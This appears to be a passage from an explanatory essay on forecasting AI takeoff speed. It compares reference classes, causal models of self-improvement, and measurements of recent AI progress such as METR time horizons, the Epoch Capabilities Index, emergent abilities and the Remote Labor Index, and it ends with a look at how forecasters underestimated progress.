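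Both sides use the same class, inventions, but reach opposite conclusions because each picks a single example from it. Counting every example is better, since it at least shows that cases like the bomb are rarer than cases like the computer. But AI Impacts and Sempere both counted, and got 32 and 8 percent. People have proposed several other ways to settle the disagreement.

**Causal models.** Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* listed most of these analogies. According to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky found them too contradictory to settle the question and proposed reasoning about how AI would work instead. Alexander explores this approach by imagining that Elon Musk has a computer for a brain and can improve it himself. If his first breakthrough takes a year, the next might take longer, because he has already made the easiest improvement, or less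 time, because he is now smarter.

Infinitely many breakthroughs fit into ten years if each takes 90 percent as long as the one before, but only seven fit if each takes 110 percent as long. The model shows that the outcome depends on this ratio, which the analogies never did, but it doesn't provide the ratio's value. The obvious place to look for it is the history of research, and using that history requires deciding which research resembles an AI improving itself. Yudkowsky's own paper uses historical observations, including human evolution, to set limits on such numbers.

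Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that forecasters should stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, which judges a case by others like it rather than by its own details. But people had begun to apply it to trend extrapolation, loose analogies, deference to experts and even a general suspicion of strange ideas. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts does not show that all these other methods work. Kokotajlo advises naming the specific method instead, which would make it clear that "computers were slow, so AI will be slow" is an analogy with a single case and not a base rate. Naming the method would not, however, help anyone choose between two real base rates.

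**Weighting several classes.** A forecaster can also combine several classes, as Davidson did in his forecast of AGI. Suppose the classes are the AI Impacts collection at 32 percent, Sempere's survey at 8 percent, and the two AI trends. Neither AI trend had a large jump, but with only two cases, Laplace's rule still gives a probability of 1/(2 + 2), or 25 percent. The weighted average is 18 percent if Sempere's survey gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each. It is 24 percent if the AI Impacts collection gets half instead.

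People who disagree about the weights can therefore still reach fairly similar estimates, which is an advantage. But the weighted average can never fall outside the range of the classes it combines. If Yudkowsky is right that self-improving AI is unlike any earlier technology, all three figures could be far too low. Both AI trends also belong to the AI Impacts collection, so averaging the classes counts some evidence twice.

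Christiano's takeoff test fixes its measure, world output, in advance. Because the test is precise, Metaculus users could estimate the probability of a slow takeoff, which they put at 69 percent in early 2022, slightly lower than before his debate with Yudkowsky. Agreeing on a measure also stops people from later choosing one that suits them. The choice affects how fast progress looks, since *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* shows recent AI progress as a shallow straight line on one measure and a steep upward curve on another.

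It is hard to find a measure on which the two sides disagree early enough. Yudkowsky expects fairly steady progress until a sudden catastrophe, so most measures would look the same under both views until then. He and Christiano needed months to agree on a bet about the Mathematical Olympiad, and even that bet provided little evidence about takeoff.

People betting on a jump need to agree on the curve they fit to past progress as well as on the measure. Two shipbuilders in 1852 could have bet on whether the tonnage of the largest ship would jump by more than a century of progress within ten years. After the *Great Eastern* was launched, both could have claimed to have won, one by fitting an exponential curve to past tonnage and the other by fitting a hyperbola.

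## Recent AI progress on different measures

Judging whether recent AI progress has been smooth requires an agreed measure and an agreed curve, as does betting on a jump. Several groups now publish records of AI ability that go back years, and the shape of recent progress differs across these records.

### Time horizons

The best-known record comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,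 the curve is logistic, which means roughly that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

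Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. These objections matter more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. If the people METR hired took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. However, an error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and the data are weakest for long tasks. In early 2026, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others.

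### Seven months or 3.6 months

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

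Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven is about 1.9 times as fast, but the two figures don't show that progress sped up between the two publications. METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 in January 2026 and published doubling times for both, fitted from three different starting points.

| Start of the fitted period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
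| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the old tasks had already shown for the period since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had also mentioned a possible doubling time of four months in 2024. Progress did accelerate from around 2024, and most of the difference between seven months and 3.6 months therefore comes from where the fit begins.

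The choice of tasks matters nearly as much. On the old tasks, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released 21 months later, had a horizon of 138 minutes. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.6 and 214 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon therefore doubled every 5.2 months on the old tasks and every 3.6 months on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

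Individual measurements are too uncertain to reveal a jump. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its apparent lead over the trend might have been a statistical artifact. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year. METR warned that the tasks it used in early 2026 could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the November update added longer ones.

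### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark, or standard test, can rarely follow AI for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, their results show which is harder, so a chain of overlapping tests can link models that never took the same one. Epoch AI fits the formula

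expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On this scale, equal gaps mean equal changes in the logarithm of the odds of success on any one test. The scale is an interval scale only if the logistic formula is right, since a different formula could stretch part of it and turn a straight trend into a curve. The size of the change also differs between tests. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by 19 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but only by 3 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08.

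The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Lee calculated separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Linear growth on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year would make the horizon about seven times as long each year.

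### A jump followed by a steeper trend

Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that the score rose by 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

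In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether the change was a one-time jump or a faster rate of improvement. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizons, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

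The jump was small by the years-of-progress method. In June 2024 the record on the index was 130, and in September o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, reached 136.6. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months. It took three, so the jump put progress about ten months ahead of trend. The steeper trend mattered more, because it added another 8 points every year.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule one out. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers.

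Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record in November 2026, with 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is above the trend for reasoning models but is only one data point. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by November, so the new model was roughly five months ahead of that pace. This lead is not much larger than some revisions to the index. Epoch raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169, which is equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress.

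### A possible second acceleration

METR also examined whether AI is now speeding up its own development at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before on the company's own index, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

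The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a different cause: Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the overall frontier had sped up both times, it would now be moving four times as fast as the original trend, and it isn't. This explanation fits the public index well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, answers that public models alone might suggest a single speedup, but Anthropic's unreleased models show continuing acceleration.

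Analysts also disagree about how much spending contributed to the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If AI assistance is the main cause, other companies that rely heavily on AI for research should soon show a second acceleration too.

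### How scoring creates jumps

Some jumps come from how a test is scored. Suppose an answer needs ten steps, a model has the same probability of getting each step right, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The table shows how often the model gets the whole answer right, and how many steps in a row it has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake.

| Accuracy per step | Full marks on ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
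|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 693 |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of less than a quarter, the share of full marks rises eightfold. Above 0.99 the test is nearly useless, because a tenfold cut in errors adds only nine percentage points to that share. The last column resembles a time horizon, and it keeps growing as long as errors keep falling. If the chance of a mistake is low and the same at every step, halving it doubles the length of task a system can manage.

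*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes abilities that small models lack and large models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, models scored near zero over several tenfold increases in training computation and then improved sharply. If large models can suddenly gain abilities, tests on small models give little warning of them.

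The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92 percent of the reported cases in a large collection of tests used one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When they instead counted how much of an arithmetic answer was wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Longer tests also helped show gradual improvement, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

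Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the sharp curves, but the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, since a bank cannot use a sum with one of its ten digits wrong. Scoring also does not explain every case. In 2024, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reported tests on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Some sharp rises can still be predicted. The same year, Snell and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that extra training on a task brings out the ability in weaker models. In some cases, this let them predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

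### GPT-3's prediction error and its abilities

The argument over GPT-3 is about the same gap between a smooth quantity and a useful one. A language model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text is called the loss. Brown and colleagues, who presented GPT-3 in 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that the loss followed

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation used in training. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10 percent, and GPT-3 lay close to the line through the smaller models. People who expect gradual progress can fairly say that it was on trend.

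GPT-3's abilities were harder to predict than its loss. The next-largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10 percent of three-digit additions, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, solved 80 percent. By the formula, GPT-3's loss was only about 12 percent lower. Nobody had a formula to convert loss into an arithmetic score, so a forecaster could have predicted the loss exactly and still been surprised by what the model could do.

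This supports Yudkowsky's worry about warning more than his expectation of an underlying jump. It also limits a recent proposal to track the pace of AI using perplexity, a measure calculated directly from the loss. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity in November 2026 and suggested this use. Perplexity would be a good way to detect an acceleration in training, but governments could not use it to predict which abilities to expect.

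### Paid work and productivity

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what customers want. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

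The sixteenfold rise in 13 months may look abrupt partly because this score is also all-or-nothing. If each project had ten parts that all had to be good enough, the success rate on each part would have risen from 69 percent to 86 percent for the models that scored 21 percent, and then to 92 percent. Real projects are not this uniform, so the calculation shows only that steady improvement could produce such a rise. The all-or-nothing score is still the relevant measure for freelancers, because customers pay for finished projects.

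Records from inside AI companies show slower but still rapid change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

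Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Capabilities Index and METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam says the gap at OpenAI is also widening. If so, benchmark trends exaggerate the pace of progress as well as the level of capability. The comparison is rough because a company's own specialists may do in minutes what takes METR's contractors hours.

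Tasks that require judgment may account for part of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Productivity across the US economy has not jumped. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. National productivity covers much work that AI does not yet do. If AI halved the time needed for 5 percent of all working hours, productivity would rise by only about 2.6 percent, which could be hard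 to distinguish from ordinary variation. These figures show that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they could look much the same whether AI's abilities were improving smoothly or in jumps.

### What forecasters missed

If AI progress had jumped above its earlier trend, forecasters who followed that trend should have greatly underestimated it. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecasts furthest below the actual results came from the public and from superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions. AI experts were closer but also expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

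Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

The FrontierMath miss looks enormous partly because percentages move quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. If FrontierMath scores rose as steeply with Epoch's index as ARC-AGI scores do, going from 32 to 94 percent would take about 17 points on the index, or 14 months at the recent rate. An error of more than a year is serious, but it can be explained without a sudden jump in capabilities.

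METR's figures allow a more direct check. In the 20 months between its March 2025 paper and its November 2026 update, the horizon it reported rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours. Doubling every four months would have produced that increase, while doubling every seven months would have led to only 6 hours. The match with the four-month rate is partly luck, because the tasks had changed, but the faster trend was already visible when the forecasts were made. Most forecasters seem to have underrated a steep trend in these 18 months, perhaps because they gave too much weight to the slower years before 2024. Errors in forecasts made before the first reasoning models are more understandable, because the trend itself changed after those forecasts.
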